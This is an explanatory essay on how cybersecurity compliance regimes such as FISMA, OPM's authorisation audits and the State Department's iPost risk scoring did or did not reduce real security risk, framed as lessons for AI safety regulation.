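# Cybersecurity compliance and actual security: which rules reduced risk, and what AI safety rules can learn from them

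## What a security compliance regime is, and how compliance can part from security

A cybersecurity compliance regime is a set of security requirements together with the checks and penalties that enforce them. Some regimes are laws, such as the US statute FISMA, which binds federal agencies. Others are industry standards written into contracts, such as PCI DSS, which binds businesses that handle payment card data. Such regimes have spread since the early 2000s. Some led organisations to fix the weaknesses that attackers use, while others produced certificates and documents but intruders kept getting in. Legislators have begun to write similar duties for developers of advanced AI, and they can learn from the long record of such duties in cybersecurity.

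### How an intrusion works

An intrusion usually begins when an attacker exploits a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its set-up, or deceives a person. Suppose a company runs a gateway through which staff log in from home, and a flaw in the gateway lets a stranger run commands on it without a password. The attacker scans the internet for gateways of that model, sends the right request and controls one machine inside the company. The attacker then looks for stored passwords, tries them on neighbouring machines and moves through the network until he or she gains administrator rights. Finally, the attacker copies the customer database, or encrypts it and demands a ransom, sometimes after deleting the backups.

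Attackers break into systems in many different ways. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the security firm Mandiant's yearly summary of its investigations, attributes 32% of 2025 intrusions to exploited software vulnerabilities, 11% to voice phishing (a phone call that talks an employee into giving access) and 6% to email phishing. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual breach report also ranks exploited vulnerabilities first. They displaced stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

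A control is a specific safeguard against some step of this sequence, such as a firewall, a password rule or staff training. A patch is a software maker's fix for a vulnerability. Installing it is one form of remediation, and disabling or disconnecting the affected system is another. An audit checks whether the controls exist and operate. Scanning tools now do part of this work by comparing a machine's settings with a published benchmark. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026) describes how each control in such a benchmark comes with a requirement, an audit procedure and steps for fixing a failure. The same paper cautions that compliance with a framework does not guarantee security.

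### The chain from threat to consequence

Every regime depends on six steps. Somebody identifies a threat, and a rule names a control against it. The organisation produces evidence that the control is in place, which may be only its own formal statement, called an attestation. An assessor examines the evidence and reaches a verdict, often a certification, and a consequence follows. The example of an imaginary clinic subject to a patching rule shows how each step can fail.

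| Link | At the clinic | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers use flaws in software that faces the internet | Attackers switch to phoning the help desk for a password reset |
| Required control | Install critical patches within 30 days | Attackers use the flaw in the first week |
| Evidence | A scanner's report on every machine in the inventory | An old imaging server is missing from the inventory |
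| Assessor | A firm that the clinic hires once a year | The firm wants next year's contract and inspects ten machines of the clinic's choosing |
| Verdict | Pass or fail, valid for 12 months | The pass describes one day in March, and by June patching has stopped |
| Consequence | A fine of $5,000 for a fail | Replacing the imaging server costs $80,000, so the clinic pays the fine |

One broken link is enough to expose the patients' records, however sound the others are. The problem with the 30-day deadline also occurs in practice. Kutscher gives the mean time to exploit a vulnerability as an estimated minus seven days, which means that attackers routinely start before a patch exists. Defenders are also slow to patch. The trade outlet CyberScoop reported that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found a median of 43 days to fully patch the vulnerabilities that the US cyber agency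 CISA lists because attackers have used them. A shorter deadline would help with slow patching but not with attacks that precede the patch. For those, the clinic needs another control, such as a network divided so that the gateway has no route to the records.

A compliance assessment can fail a system that is protected or pass one that is not. A clinic that disconnects its imaging server has protected it, yet may fail a rule that covers only patches. The more familiar error is to pass an organization that is later breached. The US retailer Target was certified as compliant when intruders took its card data in 2013. Box-ticking means passing a check without achieving the protection it is meant to show, and it can happen without anyone lying. The clinic could submit a scanner report in good faith, and an honest assessor could accept it, while the forgotten server was still running.

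Good auditing also cannot fix a badly chosen requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, gives the example of a company whose only claim is that it thought about safety before releasing a system. An auditor could verify that claim, but the public would gain very little from it.

### Four kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of an organisation's work. A prescriptive rule requires a specific action, such as installing patches within 30 days. A process-based rule, which they call management-based, requires the organisation to plan by analysing its risks, writing procedures, training staff and reviewing the plan. An outcome-based rule, which they call performance-based, sets a condition but leaves the means open, for example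 that nobody outside the clinic can reach patient records without authorisation. Meeting that condition on the day of a test does not guarantee the security outcome, which is that no record is ever lost. Liability for harm prescribes nothing in advance but makes the organisation pay if the harm occurs. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* treats it as a separate rule design.

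Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right kind of rule depends on how alike the regulated firms are and how easily the regulator can measure results. Prescriptive rules suit firms with similar operations and stable technology, while outcome-based rules suit cases where results are easy to measure. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, the theoretical case for process-based rules is strong, because each firm knows its own hazards better than any official does. Much of cybersecurity seems to fit this last case, since organisations run very different systems and data on security outcomes are scarce.

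A firm can plan badly on purpose. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to plan, at cost C, and then whether to carry out the plan, for a payoff M that it learns only after planning. Without regulation, the firm plans if the expected payoff E(M) exceeds C, and then acts if M turns out to be positive. The regulator can penalize the firm for not planning, for not carrying out the plan, or for both. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required only planning, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Requiring only planning works where the firm's interests overlap with the public's. Where protection costs the firm more than it returns, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common case, the regulator has to enforce both stages.

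Enforcement can also discourage firms from looking for hazards. Suppose an analysis has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves a firm $1 million. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the analysis is worth doing if it costs less than that. If it also has a 10% chance of finding a hazard that the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, the expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is financially better off not doing it. A company deciding how hard to search its own network for vulnerabilities faces the same calculation.

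Inspectors often cannot tell whether a plan is serious or exists only on paper. Under a food safety rule of this type, US officials visited fish processors once a year. In about half of the visits, the production line they had selected was idle, so they could only review paperwork. Inspectors were on site continuously at meat plants, but they lacked the expertise to judge a plant's plan and could judge only whether the plant followed it.

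Outcome-based rules avoid some of these problems but have others. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) finds that they can work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Coglianese's shorter essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives examples. Volkswagen evaded a US emissions limit for seven years. Makers of medicine bottles met a standard for child resistance with caps so stiff that frustrated adults left the bottles open, which raised the risk of poisoning. Coglianese concludes that the supposed superiority of such rules rests mostly on theory, but does not conclude that regulators should avoid them.

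Liability targets harm directly, but it can still deter too little. According to the National Academies, firms may believe they won't have an incident, bankruptcy and insurance limit what they pay, and the gains from misconduct may exceed the eventual penalty. Where the harm could be catastrophic, relying only on penalties after the fact may be unacceptable.

### Why effort moves towards what the audit covers

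Even an honest firm responds to what an auditor looks at. The standard account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies an employer and a worker who has several tasks, only some of them measurable. Rewards in this setting both motivate effort and redirect it between tasks. In the paper's opening example, teachers paid according to test scores may work harder at the basic skills that the tests cover and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

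A small calculation with invented numbers carries the argument over to security. A team has 100 hours a month. It spends *a* hours on audited work, such as patch reports and training records, and *b* hours on work that no auditor examines, such as hunting for intruders. The team maximises p√a + q√b, where p and q are the weights that its managers put on each kind of work, and the square roots express diminishing returns. At the best split, one more hour earns the same on either side:

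p / (2√a) = q / (2√b), and therefore a/b = (p/q)².

When p equals q, the team splits its time 50/50. A new regime doubles p, because the firm now loses a contract if it fails an audit. The ratio a/b becomes 4, and the split moves to 80/20.

Whether this is good news depends on how well the audited work protects against attackers. Let true protection be k√a + √b, where a is audited work, b is unaudited work, and k is the value of audited work relative to unaudited work.

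| k | Protection at 50/50 | Protection at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| 1.39 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 22.4 |

The regime makes the firm less safe if the audited controls matter little (k = 0.2) and safer if they matter a lot (k = 2). The break-even is near k = 1.39. It is above 1 because the even split was already best for two equally useful kinds of work, so the audited kind has to be clearly more useful before a shift this large makes the firm safer.

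The top row is also an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. An official who tracked only the audited work would see its yield, √a, rise by 26% while true protection fell by 26%. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) accepts that the law limits automated checks, and adds that human auditors have a related weakness because they may focus on whatever is easy to verify.

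These figures assume that the team has a fixed 100 hours. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker can supply more total effort when the reward rises, and a firm that fears an audit can hire more people. With k at 0.2 and 80% of the hours going to audited work, protection returns to its old level once the team has about 184 hours. At 250 hours, unaudited work is back to its original 50 hours, and all the added audited work is a gain. A regime that measures less useful work can therefore still improve security if it brings in enough new money. Some testimony suggests that regimes do bring in effort. Participants at a 2025 meeting on government software security, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), called compliance a significant force for better security, and the report attributes the adoption of software ingredient lists largely to it. Participants also said that compliance does not motivate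 people. These are practitioners' impressions, which cannot show how much of the effort was new and how much firms moved from other work.

The two kinds of work may also help each other. An accurate inventory compiled for an auditor also makes it easier to hunt for intruders, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger when the tasks help each other in this way. When the tasks compete and the unmeasured one is indispensable, the best contract in their model pays a fixed wage with no bonus. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For a firm under audit, this would mean a compliance team and a separate security team whose hours the compliance team cannot take.

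### Six questions to ask of any regime

1. **What does it measure?** A regime may look at documents, at the settings of machines or at how a system stands up to a simulated attack. The answer largely determines k.

2. **Who checks?** Private assessors can specialise, and they stretch a regulator's small staff. Coglianese and Lazer nevertheless expect them to be at least marginally laxer than public inspectors when the firm under inspection chooses and pays them.

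3. **How often?** An occasional visit can confirm that a firm has bought expensive equipment. Routine habits call for almost continuous observation, because a firm may keep them up only while the inspector is there, and patching is a routine habit. Random spot-audits are a cheaper substitute, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes them to keep checklists from hardening into ritual.

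4. **What does failure cost?** The figure that counts is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, set against the price of complying. Lost contracts and higher insurance premiums belong in the sum along with fines.

5. **How fast do the requirements change?** Attackers adapt, and k falls when the rules stay put. A standard built around email filters covers less of the danger now that voice phishing accounts for more intrusions than email phishing does.

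6. **Do results feed back?** Somebody has to compare the verdicts with what later happened and rewrite the requirements accordingly. The US government first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and changed the test only after it became apparent that bags which passed were a danger to children and smaller adults.

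## FISMA and the paperwork of certifying US federal systems

The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which became law on 17 December 2002, is a process-based rule that covers a whole government. GAO's *Information Security* (2004), a report to Congress by its audit office, lists what each federal agency must have: periodic risk assessments, policies based on them, security plans, staff training, tests of every major system at least once a year, a process for fixing the weaknesses they find, procedures for handling incidents, and plans for keeping operations going. Each agency must also keep an inventory of its major systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, supervises the agencies and reports to Congress. Each agency's inspector general (its independent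 internal watchdog) or an outside auditor evaluates its programme every year.

FISMA's best-known procedure, certification and accreditation, comes from an older OMB rule, not from the Act itself. From the mid-1980s, OMB required an official to vouch for the safeguards of each computer system. After 2002, it made this requirement a key measure of FISMA compliance.

### One system, from category to signature

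Suppose an agency runs a database of disability claims. Under NIST's May 2004 guide, staff first categorise the system as low, moderate or high impact, based on how much harm would result if someone read, altered or blocked its data. A leak of claimants' medical details would do serious harm, so they rate the database at least moderate. Staff then take the matching set of controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and the system's owner writes a security plan explaining how the database meets each one.

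The next step, certification, is a technical evaluation of the system's controls. Someone independent of the system must test it if it is moderate- or high-impact, but the agency's own staff may do a self-assessment if it is low-impact. The tester writes an assessment report, and any weaknesses go into a "plan of action and milestones", a list of repairs with dates.

The next step is accreditation, in which a senior manager decides whether the system may operate. OMB's policy is that security staff should not make this decision, because they are too close to the system. The owner sends the manager the plan, the assessment and the repair list. The manager weighs the remaining risk against the agency's need for the database and signs a letter that grants full authority to operate, grants interim authority on conditions, or refuses authority. Refusal means switching off a system that is already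 running. By granting authority, the manager accepts the risk and becomes accountable for it. The agency repeats the procedure before any significant change to the system and at least every three years, with lighter tests in between.

### From files to percentages and grades

OMB measured progress by counting signed accreditation letters. It set a goal of accrediting 80% of federal systems by the end of 2003, and agencies needed 90% for a green mark on the President's management scorecard. OMB could also deny funding to unaccredited systems. On average, 24 large agencies reported that 48% of their systems were accredited in fiscal 2002, 62% in 2003 and 63% in early 2004. Some agencies moved much faster, including the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which went from none to 91% in a year.

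The departments of Agriculture and of Housing and Urban Development reported for early 2004 that none of their systems were certified, because their officials had come to doubt the quality of their own certifications. An agency that checked its own work could therefore look worse than one that did not. The percentages were also hard to compare, because the Defense Department counted interim approvals and the National Science Foundation did not. Agencies also needed a complete inventory of their systems to calculate the percentage, and only 13 of the 24 reported for 2003 that they had finished one.

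GAO then examined the documents for 32 important systems at four agencies, which it chose mainly because they reported high percentages. It also asked all 24 agencies what their procedures required.

| Item in the file | Agencies that said they required it (of 24) | Systems that had it (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Current risk assessment | 24 | 23 |
| Evidence that someone had tested the controls | 23 | 22 |
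| Contingency plan | 22 | 19 |
| Test of the contingency plan | 20 | 8 |
| Statement of the remaining risk | 23 | 17 |

The last row shows the most serious failure, because accreditation is meant to ensure that an official knowingly accepts a system's risk. For 15 of the 32 systems, the documents did not state that risk. Nine systems, possibly including some of those 15, had no current risk assessment, so the officials who accredited them had outdated information or none. The four agencies were not a representative sample of the government, but their high percentages should have made them favourable cases. Of the four, only the Commerce Department routinely checked the quality of its certifications.

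Congress gave agencies letter grades based on their annual reports. The criteria, according to Nextgov's *Federal computer security grade improves slightly in '07* (2008), were annual tests, repair plans, certification and accreditation, configuration management, incident response, training and inventories. The government as a whole earned a C minus for 2006 and a C for 2007, but some agencies' grades changed much more. In 2007 the Labor Department fell from a B minus to an F and the Transportation Department from a B to an F, while Homeland Security rose from a D to a B. Such large changes within a year probably reflect differences in reporting more than differences in how hard the networks were to break into.

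The Justice Department earned an A-plus for fiscal 2007 and had accredited all 225 of its systems by the end of that year. In a December 2008 audit, its inspector general, Glenn Fine, reported inadequate access controls, outdated patches and no full inventory of the devices on the networks, according to Nextgov's *Justice IG finds IT security vulnerabilities* (2008). The department scanned its machines every month but had no structured way to track whether anyone fixed the critical vulnerabilities it found. The news agency UPI quoted Fine as saying that the A-plus did not cover whether Justice had carried out its procedures, "nor did it assess the actual security of the Department's IT systems". The department redacted most of the details from the public version of the audit, which does not show that intruders used these flaws. Justice accepted the recommendations.

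### The case against FISMA, and the defence

Bruce Brody, a former security official at the Energy and Veterans Affairs departments, argued that agencies could "cook the grades". He explained in Government Executive's *FISMA Fizzles* that a bad grade brought criticism from all sides, so agencies paid to certify one system at a time until the grade improved. If a test found a hole in one system, most agencies patched it there and did not look for it elsewhere, because the grading did not reward them for doing so. An agency that tackled weaknesses across its whole network could score badly while becoming safer. Dan Matthews, the Transportation Department's former chief information officer, said this had happened there. Nextgov's *Security experts fault FISMA paperwork* reported that Brody wanted OMB to accept continuous scanning and audit logs in place of much of the paperwork.

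Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, made the harsher charge that FISMA took money away from defence. He told Government Executive that contractors recycled generic text from one certification report to the next, and that "90 percent of the money" was wasted. In testimony to Congress, Paller (2010) cited a senator's figure of $38 million for three years of reports at the State Department. He also described a power company that hired a writer instead of a security specialist because its managers valued compliance reports more. In the same testimony, he compared a 2009 audit with a list of controls that specialists in real attacks considered critical. The audit included none of the four sample tests he picked, such as measuring how long an agency takes to notice an unauthorised device on its network.

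This is the shift of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, but Paller's evidence for its size is weak. He gave no calculation for the 90% figure, and SANS trains the technical staff who would gain from a change of priorities. Only 11 of the 24 agencies could tell GAO what they spent on certification and accreditation in 2003. Together they spent $75.5 million, while federal funding for IT security that year was $4.2 billion. The other 13 agencies would have had to spend many times as much for certification to take up most of the budget. However, the official figures may leave out staff time, and it is a poor sign that so many agencies did not know the cost.

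Silvers (2006), in *Rethinking FISMA and Federal Information Security Policy*, blamed FISMA's incentives. The law seemed reasonable as written, but it gave agencies no new money for work that few employees found exciting and few voters would ask about. OMB could punish an agency by cutting its technology budget, but that would damage the systems OMB wanted to improve. With 22 of 24 agencies behind on their obligations, it could hardly punish them all. OMB could also appoint an outsider to run an agency's systems, but an overworked chief information officer might welcome that. Silvers proposed extra funds for agencies that did well, surprise inspections and a central official with the power to decide what the law required.

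Silvers's main example came from *Cobell v. Norton*, a lawsuit over trust accounts that the Interior Department managed for Native Americans. Interior had told OMB that 83% of its systems had effective security and privacy controls. The court found many vulnerabilities that called Interior's certifications into question, and ordered the department to disconnect computers holding the trust data from the internet. This was the only court case that had examined an agency's compliance, and Silvers conceded that hard data were scarce.

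FISMA also had defenders. Scott Charbo, then chief information officer at Homeland Security, held that an agency that fully complied was secure. A more careful defence is that the law and NIST's guidance were sound, but the way agencies were scored undermined them. The text of both gives this argument considerable support. FISMA requires protection in proportion to risk, yearly tests of whether controls work, and repairs. NIST's guide adds continuous monitoring and advises against running important systems with serious vulnerabilities that will be slow to fix. An agency that did all of this would have had the repair tracking that Justice lacked. But OMB and Congress chose to reward agencies for signatures, which were easy to count, so agencies produced signatures.

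Better scoring would not have solved everything. Congress had given OMB no moderate penalty, and the numbers in the annual reports came mostly from the agencies' own assessments. At OPM, the inspector general later reported serious failures, but nobody had to act on them.

### The OPM breach

OPM held background investigation files on people who applied for security clearances, including details about their close contacts. Its inspector general had criticised its security management since 2007. In 2010 the inspector general also reported that the agency's authorisations, formerly called certification and accreditation, were incomplete and of poor quality. OPM improved them, and by 2012 the inspector general no longer considered them a concern.

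The *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (12 November 2014), by the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation. OPM had been due to authorise 21 systems that year and had not finished those 11 on time. Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM operated. Two others belonged to the office that ran background investigations, and one belonged to the inspector general's own office. The audit also reported that OPM had no comprehensive inventory of its servers, databases and network devices, that it had not patched numerous servers on time, and that its systems did not require a second proof of identity besides a password.

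The inspector general believed that delays were common because there were "no consequences" for missing an authorisation. The audit recommended writing FISMA compliance into the performance standards of the managers who owned the systems, and advised OPM's director to consider shutting down the unauthorised systems. Management replied that it would keep authorisations current and ensure "no interruptions to OPM's mission and operations". It disputed that the problem was a material weakness, the most serious grade of finding. The unauthorised systems remained in operation.

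By then the intruders had been inside for more than two years. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee later reconstructed the attack, and Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) summarised their report.

| Date | What the intruders did | What OPM and its inspector general did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Gained access to the network | |
| By March 2014 | Took manuals and details of the system's design | OPM learned of this theft and began logging traffic to and from the background-investigation system |
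| May 2014 | Installed malware | |
| July–August 2014 | Copied background-investigation records | |
| November 2014 | | The inspector general reported 11 unauthorised systems |
| December 2014 | Took 4.2 million personnel records from a connected Interior Department data centre | |
| 26 March 2015 | Took 5.6 million people's fingerprints | |
| April 2015 | | OPM discovered the later breach |
| 4 June 2015 | | OPM announced a breach |

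The background files covered 21.5 million people. Some people appear in more than one of the stolen sets, so the figures cannot be added together. Because OPM kept too few logs before March 2014, nobody will ever know everything the intruders took. The House staff linked the attack to hacker groups that security firms have tied to China.

The intruders used the login of an employee of KeyPoint, a background-check contractor. According to the privacy group EPIC, they entered the network with it and installed malware that let them copy data out. At the time, 99% of users needed only a password to log in. The House staff concluded that also requiring identity cards could have significantly delayed or limited the breach. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, rejected the Republican report because it played down the contractors' role and the weak security requirements in their contracts.

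In April 2015 OPM's chief information officer halted authorisation work while the agency planned a move to a new network, and extended by memo every authorisation that had expired or would expire by September 2016. Esser (2015), the assistant inspector general for audits, told Congress in June that the work should continue because the move was likely to take a long time. CIO Dive reported that OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in the aftermath.

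### Useless paperwork, or a warning without consequences?

These events can be read as showing that the paperwork protected nobody, and the dates support that reading. The intruders got in the same year the inspector general judged that OPM's authorisation packages had become good enough, and they copied the background files about three months before the audit counted 11 missing authorisations. A signed authorisation would not have stopped somebody with a valid username and password. It is also unclear whether the intruders got in through the systems that lacked authorisation.

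The other reading is that the audit was right but nobody was required to act on it. The audit covered more than paperwork. It reported the lack of a second proof of identity, late patches and an incomplete inventory, all of which matter to an attacker. The inspector general had also criticised OPM's security management for years before the theft. Attackers took the personnel records and fingerprints after the audit came out, so faster action might still have protected some of them. In 2019 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit by affected employees go ahead. According to Courthouse News, the judges held that if the employees' account was true, carrying on as before despite repeated warnings would be a wilful failure to protect the data under the Privacy Act.

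The second reading explains more, but only for the findings that came from testing. The number of authorisations was a poor guide to where the risks were. GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017), which covers a later audit, quotes the inspector general's view that a system without authorisation is not necessarily insecure but is much more likely to have undiscovered vulnerabilities. Shutting down the 11 systems was also the kind of drastic penalty that Silvers had expected officials to avoid, since other agencies depended on OPM's background checks. The proposal to judge system owners on compliance was milder and more practical, but it came too late to protect the background files.

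Pressure after the breach did not reliably improve the checks either. The number of systems without a valid authorisation rose to as many as 23 in fiscal 2015. OPM then ran a "sprint" to authorise its systems, but the inspector general found that the assessors had lacked the accurate, complete information they needed to judge the risks. OPM's network tests had probably missed vulnerabilities that a thorough test would have found. In 2017 the inspector general still rated the authorisation process a material weakness, according to FCW's *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017).

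### The 2014 revision and the maturity ratings

Congress revised FISMA in December 2014, a month after the OPM audit and the same month that the intruders took the personnel records. The new Federal Information Security Modernization Act required OMB to remove wasteful reporting and agencies to tell Congress about major incidents within days. It also let the Department of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which order agencies to fix specific problems. OMB had already begun to loosen the three-year cycle by allowing agencies to authorise systems on the basis of continuous monitoring. The State Department's risk scoring was the best-known example of this approach. OPM could not use this option in 2014 because its monitoring was not mature enough.

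Inspectors general now rate agencies on a five-level maturity scale: ad hoc, defined, consistently implemented, managed and measurable, and optimised. For patching, an agency with a written policy that staff follow unevenly would be at the second level, and one that follows its policy everywhere would be at the third. To reach the fourth, which normally counts as effective, an agency would also have to measure how well its patching works and use the results to improve it. On this scale, Justice's monthly scans would have earned little credit without a way to track the repairs.

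The scale sets a higher standard than a count of signed letters did, and most large agencies fell short of it. For fiscal 2020, inspectors general judged the security programmes of only seven of 23 large civilian agencies effective. In 2022 GAO criticised the ratings because OMB's guidance let inspectors general reach their overall verdicts in different ways, and because a choice between "effective" and "not effective" hid large differences between agencies. GAO recommended clearer guidance and a more precise overall rating scale.

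## Replacing periodic reports with continuous measurement

The State Department began scoring the security of its computers in July 2008, more than six years before Congress revised FISMA. It had good reason to try another method, because Congress had given it four Fs and a D-minus in the first five years of grading, and three years of certification reports had cost it $38 million. Those reports also went out of date quickly. In its reply to a later GAO review, the department estimated that its network underwent 150 to 200 significant software changes every week, or about 24,000 in the three years between certifications.

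Senator Thomas Carper said at an October 2009 hearing that certification cost about $1.3 billion a year across the government (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *More Security, Less Waste*, 2010). He also said that agencies had spent roughly $40 billion on cybersecurity in the seven years since FISMA passed. At that rate, certification would have taken a little under a quarter of the money, though Carper complained that OMB did not track such spending.

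FISMA's critics wanted better measures as well as more frequent measurement. In FCW's *Improve FISMA processes now, experts say*, Paller called in February 2007 for continuous measurement with "attack-based metrics". He gave the example of US Military Academy cadets, 80% of whom fell for targeted phishing emails in a test after four hours of training on them. An agency counting course completions would have recorded a success. Paller wanted agencies to count how many people resisted the attack instead. The State Department's program did much more to make measurement frequent than to improve the measures.

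### From a scan to a grade

The program, called iPost, collected results from vulnerability scanners and from the software that managed the department's Windows computers. Streufert (2010), the department's chief information security officer, wrote in *Federal Information Security* that scanners checked every machine at least once every 36 hours for eight kinds of problem and twice a month for unsafe settings.

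Each weakness earned points, and more points meant more risk. For software flaws, iPost started from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale of severity from 0 to 10. Simply adding these ratings would have made two flaws rated 4 look as bad as one flaw rated 8, which is far more dangerous. State therefore cubed each rating and divided by 100:

points = rating³ / 100

A flaw rated 10 still scored 10 points, but a flaw rated 4 scored only 0.64. Other weaknesses had fixed scores. An imaginary computer at a consulate might have scored as follows.

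| Weakness | Points |
|---|---|
| One flaw rated 10 | 10.00 |
| One flaw rated 8 | 5.12 |
| Two flaws rated 4 | 1.28 |
| A missing high-risk patch for another flaw | 9.00 |
| An unapproved version of a standard program | 5.00 |
| **Total** | **30.40** |

iPost added up the points for all the machines in an office and divided by the number of machines, which made large and small offices comparable. Suppose the consulate has three other computers, one with an unapproved program (5 points) and two with nothing wrong. Its total is 35.4 and its average 8.85. Fixing the flaw rated 10 brings the average down to 6.35, while fixing both flaws rated 4 brings it down only to 8.53, so the administrator knows where to start. The points disappear only when a later scan no longer finds the weakness.

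Senior managers received a letter grade for their office every month. On the first scale, an average of 40 points or less earned an A+, so an office could get top marks with four flaws of maximum severity on every machine. The State Department defended this lenient scale by arguing that nobody would see progress if every office started with a D or an F. By late 2009 too many offices had As and Bs, and the department began to make each grade three times harder to earn.

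A bad grade brought embarrassment and, after three months at C-minus or below, a warning letter. Government Executive's *Chief of the Year* (2010) quoted a Homeland Security official who admired this use of people's competitive instincts. Administrators seem to have valued the vulnerability scores more than the rankings. Of 40 who answered a GAO survey, 32 found the points for each vulnerability very or moderately helpful in deciding what to fix, but only 22 found their office's rank that helpful. GAO cautioned that its sample was not representative.

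The contest also had to seem fair. Embassies got poor grades because their administrative software used an outdated version of Java that only headquarters could update. In March 2009 the State Department began assigning the points for that problem to the headquarters executive responsible for the software instead of to the embassies.

### The 90% fall in measured risk

In May 2009, Streufert (2009), in *Cybersecurity*, reported that the points on State's main unclassified network had fallen by nearly 80% at overseas sites and 55% at domestic ones. Streufert later testified that the falls over the year to July 2009 were nearly 90% and 89%. The domestic total therefore dropped from 45% of its starting level to 11% in under three months, which Streufert did not explain in either testimony. State told GAO that the overall reduction had reached 93% by July 2010.

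The points covered only certain weaknesses on Windows machines on one network, but the claim became broader as others repeated it. Carper, citing the department, told the Senate hearing that State had cut the risk to the whole agency by 90%. Route Fifty (2009) reported that State had also cut its certification costs by 62%, again according to the department.

The best evidence that the points changed behaviour is State's response to Operation Aurora, an attack on Google that exploited flaws in Internet Explorer and became public in January 2010. State had to patch 94,200 workstations. Officials could raise the weight of any problem, as FedTech (2012) explained, and for this one they abandoned the ten-point ceiling and created a "special threat designation". Within six days, 85% of the department's computers had the patch, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012). That is far quicker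 than the 43-day median in Verizon's study, although that median is for full patching, which is harder than reaching 85%. Such a widely reported attack would have hurried any department, so the points cannot explain all of the speed. But certification every three years gave officials no comparable way to make one flaw every office's top priority.

### What GAO found in 2011

GAO agreed that iPost had improved security. Administrators found weaknesses sooner than they had under certification alone, and fixed them faster. But the score left out about 5,000 routers and switches, along with firewalls, databases, mainframes and every computer that did not run Windows. State had chosen the score's ten categories of weakness because its tools already collected the data.

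State also used the public severity ratings without adjusting them for each machine's role in its network, so a flaw on a lobby computer counted as much as the same flaw on a server full of visa records. Averaging makes this problem worse. In an office of 200 machines, a flaw rated 10 on the most important server adds only 0.05 to the average, even though an intruder may need access only to that server.

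The data were patchy too. iPost's documentation called for a vulnerability scan of every machine each week. GAO checked 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010 and found that only 7% had reached every Windows machine. Another 28% had reached fewer than two-fifths of a site's machines. Departmental reports gave totals ranging from about 84,000 to 121,000 for the number of machines iPost was monitoring.

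iPost did add points for machines that the scanner missed, but not many. Suppose the scanner's address list omits the consulate's worst computer for 29 days. Once iPost deletes the old results, the 16.4 points for that computer's rated flaws vanish, and 7 points for missed scans replace them. The consulate's average falls from 8.85 to 6.5, almost as far as if somebody had fixed the worst flaw. Other gaps cost more: certain failures in the management software's reporting carried at least 100 points.

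GAO warned that risk scores could fall for reasons unrelated to security. The State Department sometimes curved the scores for fairness or moved responsibility for machines between offices. When it reassigned the Java points, the embassies' scores fell before anyone had updated the software.

Even a real fall in points does not necessarily mean fewer intrusions. The State Department recorded 2,104 attack incidents in 2008 and more than 3,000 in the first half of 2010 alone, when it was reporting about 90% less measured risk. These figures count only incidents that staff noticed and reported, so the rise could reflect more attacks or better detection. The damage might also have been worse without iPost, but no comparable department without the program was available for comparison.

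The State Department rejected three of GAO's seven recommendations. It argued that nobody could cover every area of security, and that more documentation would lead back to paper compliance. GAO replied that it had not asked for total coverage and objected only to treating the score as a complete view of risk. GAO had the stronger argument, because State had excused some weaknesses for a year or more without writing repair plans, which are a useful kind of paperwork.

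The theft at OPM shows that frequent scanning can fix stale evidence but not a badly chosen measure. Weekly scans could have alerted OPM to its late patches well before the annual audit did. But iPost's password measure added points when an account that did not require a smart card kept the same password for more than 60 days. An account protected only by a password therefore got a perfect score of zero if the password changed every month. OPM's network, where nearly every user logged in with only a password, could have had a perfect score in this category every day.

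### From one department to the whole government

The Department of Homeland Security based its 2010 design for risk scoring partly on State's programme, and Streufert later moved there. Its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which began in 2012, supplies civilian agencies with monitoring tools and dashboards and sends summaries to a central federal dashboard. Central officials can therefore see some evidence without waiting for an agency's annual report, but the dashboard cannot show a machine that the agency's tools have missed. State's early success also did not guarantee lasting progress. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that State had documented a risk management programme that met federal requirements but had not fully implemented it.

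Agencies also keep data on machines they do not own. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) authorises cloud services for federal use, so that each agency does not have to start its own assessment from scratch. On the traditional route, Rev5, a cloud provider writes long descriptions of how it meets NIST's controls, and an outside assessor tests them. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a new direction, which became FedRAMP 20x.

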